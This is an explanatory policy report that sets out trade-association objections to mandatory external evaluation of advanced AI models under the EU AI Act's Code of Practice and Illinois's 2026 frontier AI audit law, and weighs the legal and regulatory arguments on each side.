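# Industry objections to mandatory external evaluation of AI models in EU and US state rules

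## The rules, the objectors and three kinds of outside check

In an external evaluation of an AI model, people independent of the company that built it test its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. Since 2025 the European Union and the US state of Illinois have adopted rules under which outsiders test the most advanced models or audit their developers, and technology trade associations have objected. CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected on 10 July 2025, the day the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). In CCIA's press statement *AI Act* (2025), senior policy manager Boniface de Champris called the Code's safety and security measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gave external evaluations as the example.

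De Champris acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined those measures, but he complained that key parts of the Code go further than the AI Act, the EU law that the Code helps companies follow, and that companies that sign the Code end up worse off than those that do not. He gave no cost estimate and did not say which part of the external evaluation clause he found excessive. American associations have since argued at greater length, but in Illinois they objected to an audit of the developer, which need not involve testing a model.

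### The trade associations

CCIA, founded in 1972 and based in Washington, lobbies governments, commissions economic studies and takes part in court cases. Its members have included Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Facebook. NetChoice represents online businesses in the United States, including Meta, YouTube and Etsy, according to CCIA's *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), which the two associations filed together. In May 2026, NetChoice opposed the Illinois bill before a House committee in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). A week later, it asked the governor to veto the bill in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026).

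TechNet has close ties to AI developers. Its *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere among its new members, and senior executives of Google and Amazon sit on its executive council. BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, represents makers of business software.

An association's position is a poor guide to what any one member thinks. NetChoice said at the end of its Illinois testimony that its views do not necessarily represent those of its members. Amazon and Google signed the Code that CCIA Europe had criticised, as did Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused and claimed that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). A company may sign without liking every clause because staying out looks worse. Whether staying out looks worse depends on how the Code relates to the AI Act.

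### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The definition that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces beside its text of the Act describes these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55 places extra duties on their providers (roughly, the companies that put them on the market), who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

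Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through what others build on the model. Because this can't be measured directly, the Act also uses training computation as a proxy, presuming that a model belongs to the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

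The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. They also warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find another way to keep the category narrow. A duty designed for a dozen of the largest developers could become much harder to defend as proportionate if it reached many smaller ones.

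The Code translates the Act's general duties into specific measures. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last contains the requirement for external evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than by another route. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also promised signatories "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" in July 2025, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

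A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods but lacks the legal certainty that signatories get. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) also makes the point about legal certainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The decision whether to sign became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, a year after the duties themselves.

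De Champris's remark that signatories are at a disadvantage still has some merit. A signatory commits to a list of measures, including external evaluation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can check the signatory's conduct against that list. A company outside the Code has made no such commitment, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Whether that is easier depends on what the AI Office will accept.

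### External evaluation under the Code

The clause that CCIA Europe singled out is Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter. Besides testing a model itself, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies. Four risks are on every signatory's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
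- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

An evaluator who knows virology may be of little use on cyberattacks, so a company may need several.

The evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before it puts a model on the market. The signatory repeats the assessment when it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update its Model Report, the safety file it gives to the AI Office, at least every six months. It need not redo work that is still valid, and it can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed.

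The Code defines independence strictly. An evaluator must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free of the signatory's control. It also needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, proper information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them.

The signatory must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its written chains of reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The signatory, not the evaluator, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explains in the Model Report whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced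 that decision.

A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is a "similarly safe or safer model", one that poses no materially greater systemic risk than a model already assessed.
- The signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

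The company applies these exemptions itself, without asking permission, but it has to justify them in the Model Report.

The comparison behind a similarly safe or safer model begins with a safe reference model. This is normally a model that has been through the full assessment, with risks the company found acceptable, and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. A model already on the market before the Code's publication can also serve, even though it never went through that assessment, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That is generous to companies with older models, though it will help them less with every generation, because the new model has to compare well with the old one on three points:

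- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, both of general capability and of capability specific to the risk. The company may disregard negligible error, and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

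The company compares its model with the reference model separately for each risk and leaves a margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Measure 3.5 of the same chapter adds a second outside check after release. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and under its disclosure procedure it can hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt here too, but failing to find evaluators does not exempt a signatory.

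The Code contains no fines, so any fine would be for breaking the Act. A signatory that skipped an evaluation without a valid exemption could no longer cite the Code as proof of compliance on that matter and would have to show in some other way that it met the Act.

### The compliance audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers. The law's annual audit requirement has no counterpart in the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

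The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, imposes its audit duty on a company, whereas the Code's duty applies to a model. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU figure. A large frontier developer is a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later, it must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

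Summaries of the law tend to describe the audit as a check on whether companies keep their own promises. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) does so, for example. That is the heart of it, but the clause is wider, since the auditor examines compliance with the whole of Section 10. Under that section a large frontier developer has to:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are broadly risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
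- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of such models
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

In its testimony, NetChoice objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The Act as enacted does not contain that phrase, so an auditor will not have to decide which risks are unreasonable.

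The auditor also does not have to test a model. The Act gives it access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not mention running experiments. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, insist on review at its own premises and require confidentiality. The Act addresses external evaluation indirectly, by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in its report on each new model how far third-party evaluators took part. If the developer has promised outside testing in its framework, the auditor can find out whether it happened.

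Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

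The Illinois Act has no equivalent of the Code's allowance for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. NetChoice's main complaint, that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist, therefore carries more weight against the Act than it would against Appendix 3.5. A developer can avoid the state audit only by complying with a federal rule that the state has designated, and the state can designate a rule only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act.

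A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework, and a published audit report could be evidence that it did. Only the Attorney General can sue.

### The regulator's evaluation

The third check is evaluation by public authorities. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as given in the July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. It may evaluate any such model if the documents and information it has requested from the provider are not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, but only if the model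 is classified as having systemic risk.

Evaluations do not follow an annual cycle, and a new release does not trigger one. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including to source code. Its detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow access up to the level the provider's own employees have.

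The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the work. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. A firm that has just tested a model for its provider under the Code might therefore have trouble qualifying to test it again for the Commission, which matters if competent firms are scarce.

Article 92 still applies to providers that sign the Code and to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, set the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, twenty times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

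### Example: a flagship model and a smaller version

Suppose such a company has signed the Code and releases two models in Europe and Illinois in March 2028. The flagship took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and outperforms everything the company has sold before. The smaller, cheaper version was trained separately and took 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Check | Flagship | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the Code | Required before release | Probably exempt |
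| Illinois compliance audit | Within the scope of the yearly audit | Outside it |
| Regulator's evaluation | Possible, not automatic | Possible, not automatic |

Both models are above the EU threshold, so the duty applies to each by default. The flagship's higher general scores will normally prevent it from counting as similarly safe or safer on biological risk, even if it is no better than its predecessor at biology. So the company has to find evaluators and give them time. If it runs a public call for 20 business days and then allows 20 more for testing, the process takes eight weeks, although some of this could overlap with the company's own preparations.

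The smaller version can use the flagship as its reference model. It scores lower throughout and has the same safeguards, so the company writes a justification and skips the external evaluation. But the flagship becomes a reference model only after the company has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The Code lets a company acting in good faith deliver that report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. If this company uses the extra time, it may have to compare the smaller version with an older model or delay its release.

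The exemption could also fail on substantive grounds. If the company offers the smaller model for download and keeps the flagship on its own servers, users can strip out the smaller model's safeguards. That model is still the weaker of the two, but the company now knows of a difference in safeguards that might raise the risk, so it may well need outside evaluators.

In Illinois, neither release triggers an audit. The company must retain an auditor in 2028 regardless, and the auditor will check whether it published the required report on the flagship and followed its framework. The smaller version is not a frontier model because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the company had made it by modifying the flagship, the flagship's training would count towards the total and the audit would cover both models.

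The AI Office does not have to act on either model. If it doubts the company's reasons for exempting the smaller one, it can request documents and, if doubts remain, test that model itself. Article 92 is therefore the main safeguard against a company that judges its own models too leniently.

If the company had never signed the Code, Appendix 3.5 would not bind it, but its position under the Illinois Act and Article 92 would be the same. It would still have to show that it had evaluated both models adequately under Article 55, and lawyers disagree about whether that article allows the Commission to expect outside testing.

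## Whether the EU AI Act allows a demand for external evaluation

Industry groups object that the AI Act does not require outside testing, so a code written to help companies follow the Act should not require it either. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, about the March 2025 third draft of the Code, lists mandatory external assessments among measures that have "no legal basis in the AI Act". That spring, ten associations, including CCIA Europe and BSA, signed a joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*, that lists the "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments" among requirements beyond the Act's scope.

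Microsoft argued from the wording of the Act in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper sent to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025. An entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists names Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

Put together, the objectors' argument has four premises:

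1. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not name an evaluator.
2. Recital 114 mentions internal and external testing, so the provider may choose between them.
3. The negotiators of the Act considered mandatory external assessment and rejected it.
4. A code of practice may explain the Act's duties but may not add to them.

The objectors conclude that the Code oversteps the Act when it makes external evaluation a requirement.

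### The wording of Article 55 and Recital 114

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Neither provision names an evaluator, and the wording is the same as in 2024, according to the annotated text in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

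The objectors are right about this, and other parts of the Act strengthen their case. Makers of some high-risk biometric systems may have to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. So the legislators knew how to provide for outside evaluators, and for general-purpose models they gave that role to experts working for the regulator.

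Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, is less helpful to the objectors. The European Commission's official text of the recital refers to adversarial testing of models, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". In its paper, Microsoft interprets this as wording that "explicitly allows providers to choose".

However, the recital does not mention a choice, and "as appropriate" can have a stricter meaning. Article 55(1)(c) uses the same words when it requires a provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Presumably, the provider must report to national authorities whenever the circumstances call for it, not only when it prefers to, and a regulator may disagree with its judgement. If the words have the same meaning in Recital 114, internal testing is enough in some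 cases but external testing is necessary in others, and a provider that tests only internally in those cases does not comply with the Act.

This reading supports a duty only in some cases. The Code's default is a duty in every case, for each systemic risk, with exceptions. Those exceptions cover many, but not all, of the cases in which outside testing would be pointless or impossible.

Suppose a start-up trains its first model above the 10²⁵ threshold, and the model is clearly weaker than those that larger companies already sell. The start-up has no older model of its own to use as a safe reference model. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a company to use another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment of that model, including the parameters, which a competitor is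 unlikely to share. The start-up therefore has to look for outside evaluators for a model that adds little to the risks already on the market, which is hard to reconcile with the words "as appropriate".

The recital is also narrower than the Code's clause. It mentions external testing in a phrase about adversarial testing, whereas Appendix 3.5 covers model evaluations in general, which can include question-and-answer sets or studies of how much a model improves what people can do. Even on the stricter reading, the recital supports outside attempts to break a model's safeguards more than it supports outside repetition of every benchmark.

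The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. The Commission therefore could not fine a company for breaching Recital 114, and a company could not rely on the recital to keep all its testing in-house if Article 55 required more.

Supporters of the Code can argue that the words "state of the art" in Article 55 do require more. If the best current practice is to have outsiders test a model, a company that relies entirely on its own staff falls short of it. Recital 116, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*, also calls for codes that "reflect the state of the art".

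But in Article 55 these words describe "protocols and tools", which are methods that both a company's own staff and outsiders can use. A supporter of external evaluation might answer that a good protocol includes independence. In many drug trials, for example, the people who assess the patients must not know who received the drug. But evaluators would first have to agree that testing an AI model properly requires something similar, and in April 2025 Microsoft described evaluation science and standards as "nascent".

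Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art in the Code's glossary as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Under that definition, outside testing could count as state of the art even if most companies did not do it. But the Act contains no such definition, and the Code's drafters cannot use their own definition to prove that they stayed within the Act.

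### The claim that negotiators rejected mandatory assessment

The Disruptive Competition Project says mandatory external assessments "were already explicitly rejected during the AI Act negotiations". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German lobby register, claims more vaguely that the Code revives ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". Neither document cites an amendment, a vote or a draft of the Act.

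The published record supports the claim only in part. In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted providers of foundation models (its term then for models of this kind) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods. It gave the involvement of independent experts as an example of such a method, and it treated model evaluation in much the same way. Its official position therefore contained no demand for mandatory external assessment that the other negotiators could have rejected. The negotiators did drop the mention of independent experts in an article that would have bound providers. The nearest equivalent in the final Act is the phrase in Recital 114.

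The Parliament, the member states and the Commission held their final talks behind closed doors in late 2023, and one of them may well have proposed a stricter rule without winning support for it. Such a failed proposal would be a good reason not to read a universal duty of external testing into Article 55, but a much weaker reason to keep that testing out of a voluntary code, since the negotiators left the words "independent external testing" in the recital.

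At least some of the Act's negotiators thought the draft Code demanded too little. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament, who had all led work on the Act for their committees or political groups, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen about the third draft. They were alarmed that the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Their complaint concerned which risks companies assess and has no direct bearing on who should assess them, but it suggests that CCIA's account of what the legislators wanted is not the only one available.

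### What a code of practice may add

Article 56, which the EU amended in 2026, governs codes of practice. In the current version, as given in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, a code is meant to contribute to "the proper application of this Regulation". The AI Office and the AI Board should aim for codes that "cover at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". The subjects for a code include "the measures, procedures and modalities for the assessment and management of the systemic risks", which must be proportionate to those risks.

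The words "at least" set a minimum, and a code that only repeated Article 55 would contain no procedures or modalities. Rules on who carries out an evaluation fit naturally into that category. Torchio and Goodger (2025) go further in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They describe codes of practice as instruments that supplement EU law with new, legally non-binding rules. If they are right, a code should not be criticized simply for adding rules.

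CCIA can point to the purpose clause, since a document that exists to help apply a law should not become a second law. The Disruptive Competition Project likewise insists that the Act is the only benchmark for the Code. The drafters accepted much of this. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that the Act's provisions had been their main guide to what the Code should cover. The disagreement is about how much detail they could add while staying within the Act.

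The Code gives companies less certainty than a safe harbour, a rule under which a regulator treats a company as compliant if it takes certain listed steps. This weakens one defence of the Code's extra detail, which is that a safe harbour can reasonably require somewhat more than the legal minimum because the company gets certainty in exchange. The Code's stated objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55(2) reserves the stronger protection, a presumption of conformity, for companies that follow European harmonised standards, the official technical standards that may eventually replace the Code. A signatory could follow Appendix 3.5 exactly and still have to defend itself under Article 55, so the industry has some reason to feel that the Code gives too little protection for what it requires.

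A simpler defence is that signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not sign can "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The 2026 amendment strengthened this defence by removing the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity. That power, which was in the 2024 text, might have extended a code's effect to companies that had not signed. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* still lists the removed power. The Commission keeps its power to adopt common rules, from which companies could not opt out, if the AI Office decides that a code is inadequate.

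The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate in August 2025. The finding is good evidence that a company which follows the Code does enough, but it does little to show that the Code does not ask for too much. Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and a code that demanded twice as much as the Act would still cover them. The Commission was also assessing a text whose drafting its own AI Office had organised.

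### How the clause changed between drafts

The drafters rewrote the requirement several times between November 2024 and July 2025, and on the whole they made it lighter.

In the first draft, the demand for external evaluation was in Sub-Measure 17.1. Signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and "to provide assurance to external actors". The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the sub-measure, compared it with Recital 114, and observed that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce that December, objected that testing by the AI Office and "undefined third parties" was a burden beyond the Act.

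Supporters of external evaluation lobbied too. In its entry in the German lobby register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (Lobbyregister, 2025), the Future of Life Institute said it wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties. It would have had less reason to campaign for this if Article 55 had plainly contained such a duty.

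The second draft followed in December 2024. The unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticised it, arguing that mandatory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. It recommended "independent testing" instead, without explaining how that would differ.

Under Measure II.11.1 of the third draft, signatories would obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Under Measure II.11.2, they would help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments after release.

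The final Code keeps both requirements but narrows the one that applies before release. The third draft called for an outside assessment of systemic risk, which included model evaluation. Appendix 3.5 calls for outside model evaluation and leaves the rest of the risk assessment to the company. That brings the clause closer to Article 55(1)(a), which is about model evaluation. The drafters also dropped the separate commitment on external assessors and put the clause in an appendix to the rules on risk analysis. They cite Article 55(1) and Recital 114 as the legal basis for those rules, though Microsoft had cited the same recital against them.

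External assessment stayed in through the final round of drafting, but Torchio and Goodger note that the drafters removed whistleblower protections and the adequacy assessments for providers. Microsoft's April paper had asked them to remove the adequacy assessments of individual models.

BSA, which had signed the joint statement in the spring, was fairly satisfied with the result. In BSA (2025), its policy director Hadrien Valembois welcomed "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", but he did not say whether this referred to external evaluation. CCIA Europe continued to object, so by July the associations no longer agreed on how far the Code exceeded the Act.

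### Microsoft's three conditions

Microsoft asked the drafters to describe external assessment as optional in Measures II.11.1 and II.11.2, rather than delete it. It proposed that the Code encourage external assessment before release when three conditions were all met. Two of these conditions correspond to exemptions in the final text.

| Microsoft's condition | Final Code |
|---|---|
| The model poses additional risks compared with existing models | A similarly safe or safer model is exempt |
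| The provider lacks the internal expertise to assess the risks | No equivalent |
| The provider can find qualified external assessors | A signatory that searches and fails to appoint any is exempt |

The third draft, which Microsoft's paper responded to, already exempted models that were sufficiently safe, so the similarity between the proposal and the final exemptions does not show that Microsoft wrote them. Even where the final text resembles the proposal, it reverses the default. Microsoft's version would have encouraged a company that met all three conditions to have the model tested but let it decline, whereas the Code requires testing unless the company can justify an exemption.

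Microsoft's wording and the Code also differ on which models a new model can be compared with. Microsoft referred to "existing" models, which could include a competitor's. The Code requires a reference model that the company knows in detail, which is usually one of its own. This difference matters a great deal to a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because its new model may be much riskier than its last one but no riskier than several already on sale. Torchio and Goodger suspect that companies will rarely use the exemption anyway. Developers want each release to stand out from the previous one, which could make external assessment the norm for new models.

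The condition about expertise would have changed the Code most, because companies that build the most capable models employ many of the top experts in testing them and could nearly always have said that they had the necessary skills. Appendix 3.5 instead requires outside evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations", however good the internal ones are.

Whether the drafters were right to leave this condition out depends on the purpose of outside testing. If the purpose is to fill gaps in a company's knowledge, Microsoft has a point, because a company with a strong team of virologists may gain little from hiring more. But a company also wants a result that lets it release its model on time, and more expertise does not remove that interest, just as having excellent accountants does not remove the need for an auditor. The first draft gave both accuracy and assurance to outsiders as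 reasons for independent testing, and in-house experts can provide only accuracy. Microsoft's paper discusses limited resources, immature standards and the small number of assessors, but not conflicts of interest.

### Whether signing leaves a company worse off

De Champris's complaint that signatories end up worse off dates from the third draft, when the Disruptive Competition Project warned that a code going beyond the Act would "disadvantage Code signatories compared to non-signatories" and so defeat its own purpose.

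In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission advised companies that do not sign the Code to carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the Code. It added that these companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they complied. A company outside the Code that had tested its flagship model only in-house would therefore have to explain why it had no external evaluation and argue that its own procedure was good enough.

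If the AI Office was not persuaded, it could evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It would then have an independent result without having to show that Article 55 required the company to obtain one. Fining the company simply because no outsider had tested the model would be a much bolder step. The company could argue in court that Article 55 does not specify who must evaluate the model, and it would have a respectable case.

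The Commission also announced further benefits of signing after CCIA's blog post appeared. Besides the more lenient approach to enforcement, Torchio and Goodger report a one-year grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025. That period is now over, so a company that signs today benefits less than one that signed in 2025. Under Article 101, though, the Commission must still take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

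CCIA's two complaints are hard to sustain together at full strength. If companies outside the Code can comply through in-house testing alone, external evaluation is an extra that signatories accept voluntarily. Signatories may be worse off, but the Commission has imposed nothing on anyone who did not agree. If companies outside the Code cannot comply without external evaluation, signatories are no worse off in this respect, but the legal objection becomes serious, because the Commission would be using a voluntary document to enforce a duty that legislators did not write into Article 55. The advice about a gap analysis goes only partway towards this, since a company can honestly report in the analysis that it used no outside evaluators and defend that decision.

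### Who signed and who refused

Most of the large Western developers signed the code despite the scope objection. Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI had committed to sign by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Microsoft committed less than four months after its German subsidiary told the economy ministry that mandatory external assessment went beyond the Act's scope. The company may have changed its mind about the law, or decided that the exemptions and lighter supervision made the clause tolerable.

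The companies' public reasons had little to do with outside evaluators. Anthropic said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed with reservations, warning that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back model development in Europe.

Meta was the only one of the largest companies that refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that Meta refused because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He did not single out external evaluation.

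xAI also complained of overreach, but its target was the copyright chapter. It considered parts of the Act and the Code outside safety to be harmful to innovation, and it accepted only the chapter that requires external evaluation.

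## The complaint that the rules are both too detailed and too vague

Industry groups complain that the rules dictate what AI companies must do in too much detail, and also that the rules are too vague for companies to understand. The Disruptive Competition Project made both complaints in one post about the third draft of the Code. It called the measures on setting up model-evaluation teams "highly prescriptive", but also wanted far more precise text with no room for ambiguity. Whether rules can have both faults depends on what "prescriptive" and "vague" mean.

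### Means, outcomes and plans

A prescriptive rule requires a company to take a specific step, such as encrypting its model's parameters. A performance standard requires a result, such as keeping the risk of a disaster below a certain level, and lets the company choose the method. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and document that it follows the plan.

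In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms are much alike, and performance standards suit cases where a regulator can measure the result. Management-based rules, in their view, are for industries where neither condition holds. In food safety, one of their examples, a factory has to work out where contamination could occur and plan how to control it.

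The measurement problem is especially severe for advanced AI, because nobody can measure how often a model causes a disaster that has never happened. The leading developers are similar to one another, but their methods change so quickly that a detailed rule could be out of date within a year.

Under management-based rules, a company can produce the paperwork and change nothing else. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) found that plants in US states with such rules on toxic chemicals cut their releases more than plants elsewhere. This shows that the approach can work, but Bennear could count the pounds of chemicals released, and AI regulators have no comparable figure.

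Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle the content in advance, whereas with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court settles it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to enforce and to follow, since every driver has to guess what a court would decide. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that is common and uniform, and standards to conduct that is rare and varied.

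On Kaplow's reasoning, the small number of advanced models released each year is a reason to prefer standards rather than rules. But it also means that courts will decide few cases from which companies could learn what a standard requires, and a ruling after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

A clause can also be both prescriptive and vague. Appendix 3.5 of the Code prescribes testing by outsiders and lists the qualifications they need, but it does not define one of them, "significant domain expertise".

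### Which of the details are binding

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that requiring evaluators to have credentials such as a PhD favours one type of evaluator without evidence that this type does better work. It added that large companies use mixed teams, in which researchers may design a test and security engineers run it.

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists a PhD as one of several "indicative" qualifications for evaluation teams. Alternatives include equivalent engineering experience, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. The binding requirement is that a team combines technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The separate clause on external evaluators does not mention degrees. The AI Office may well use the indicative list as a guide for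 them too, but a signatory does not breach the Code by hiring a skilled hacker without a degree.

The 20 business days for testing are also an example, and the binding duty is to give evaluators enough time for the risk and method in question. Microsoft's paper and CCIA's blog post criticize this sort of detail, but neither mentions the figure. The example still has some force because the Model Report must describe the resources that evaluators received, so a signatory that allowed them eight days should expect questions from the AI Office.

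In its paper, Microsoft proposed making the reporting of near misses voluntary, because their scope was unclear and the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final Code contains no general duty to report near misses, but a signatory includes data on them in its report on a serious incident if it has detected a pattern connected with that incident.

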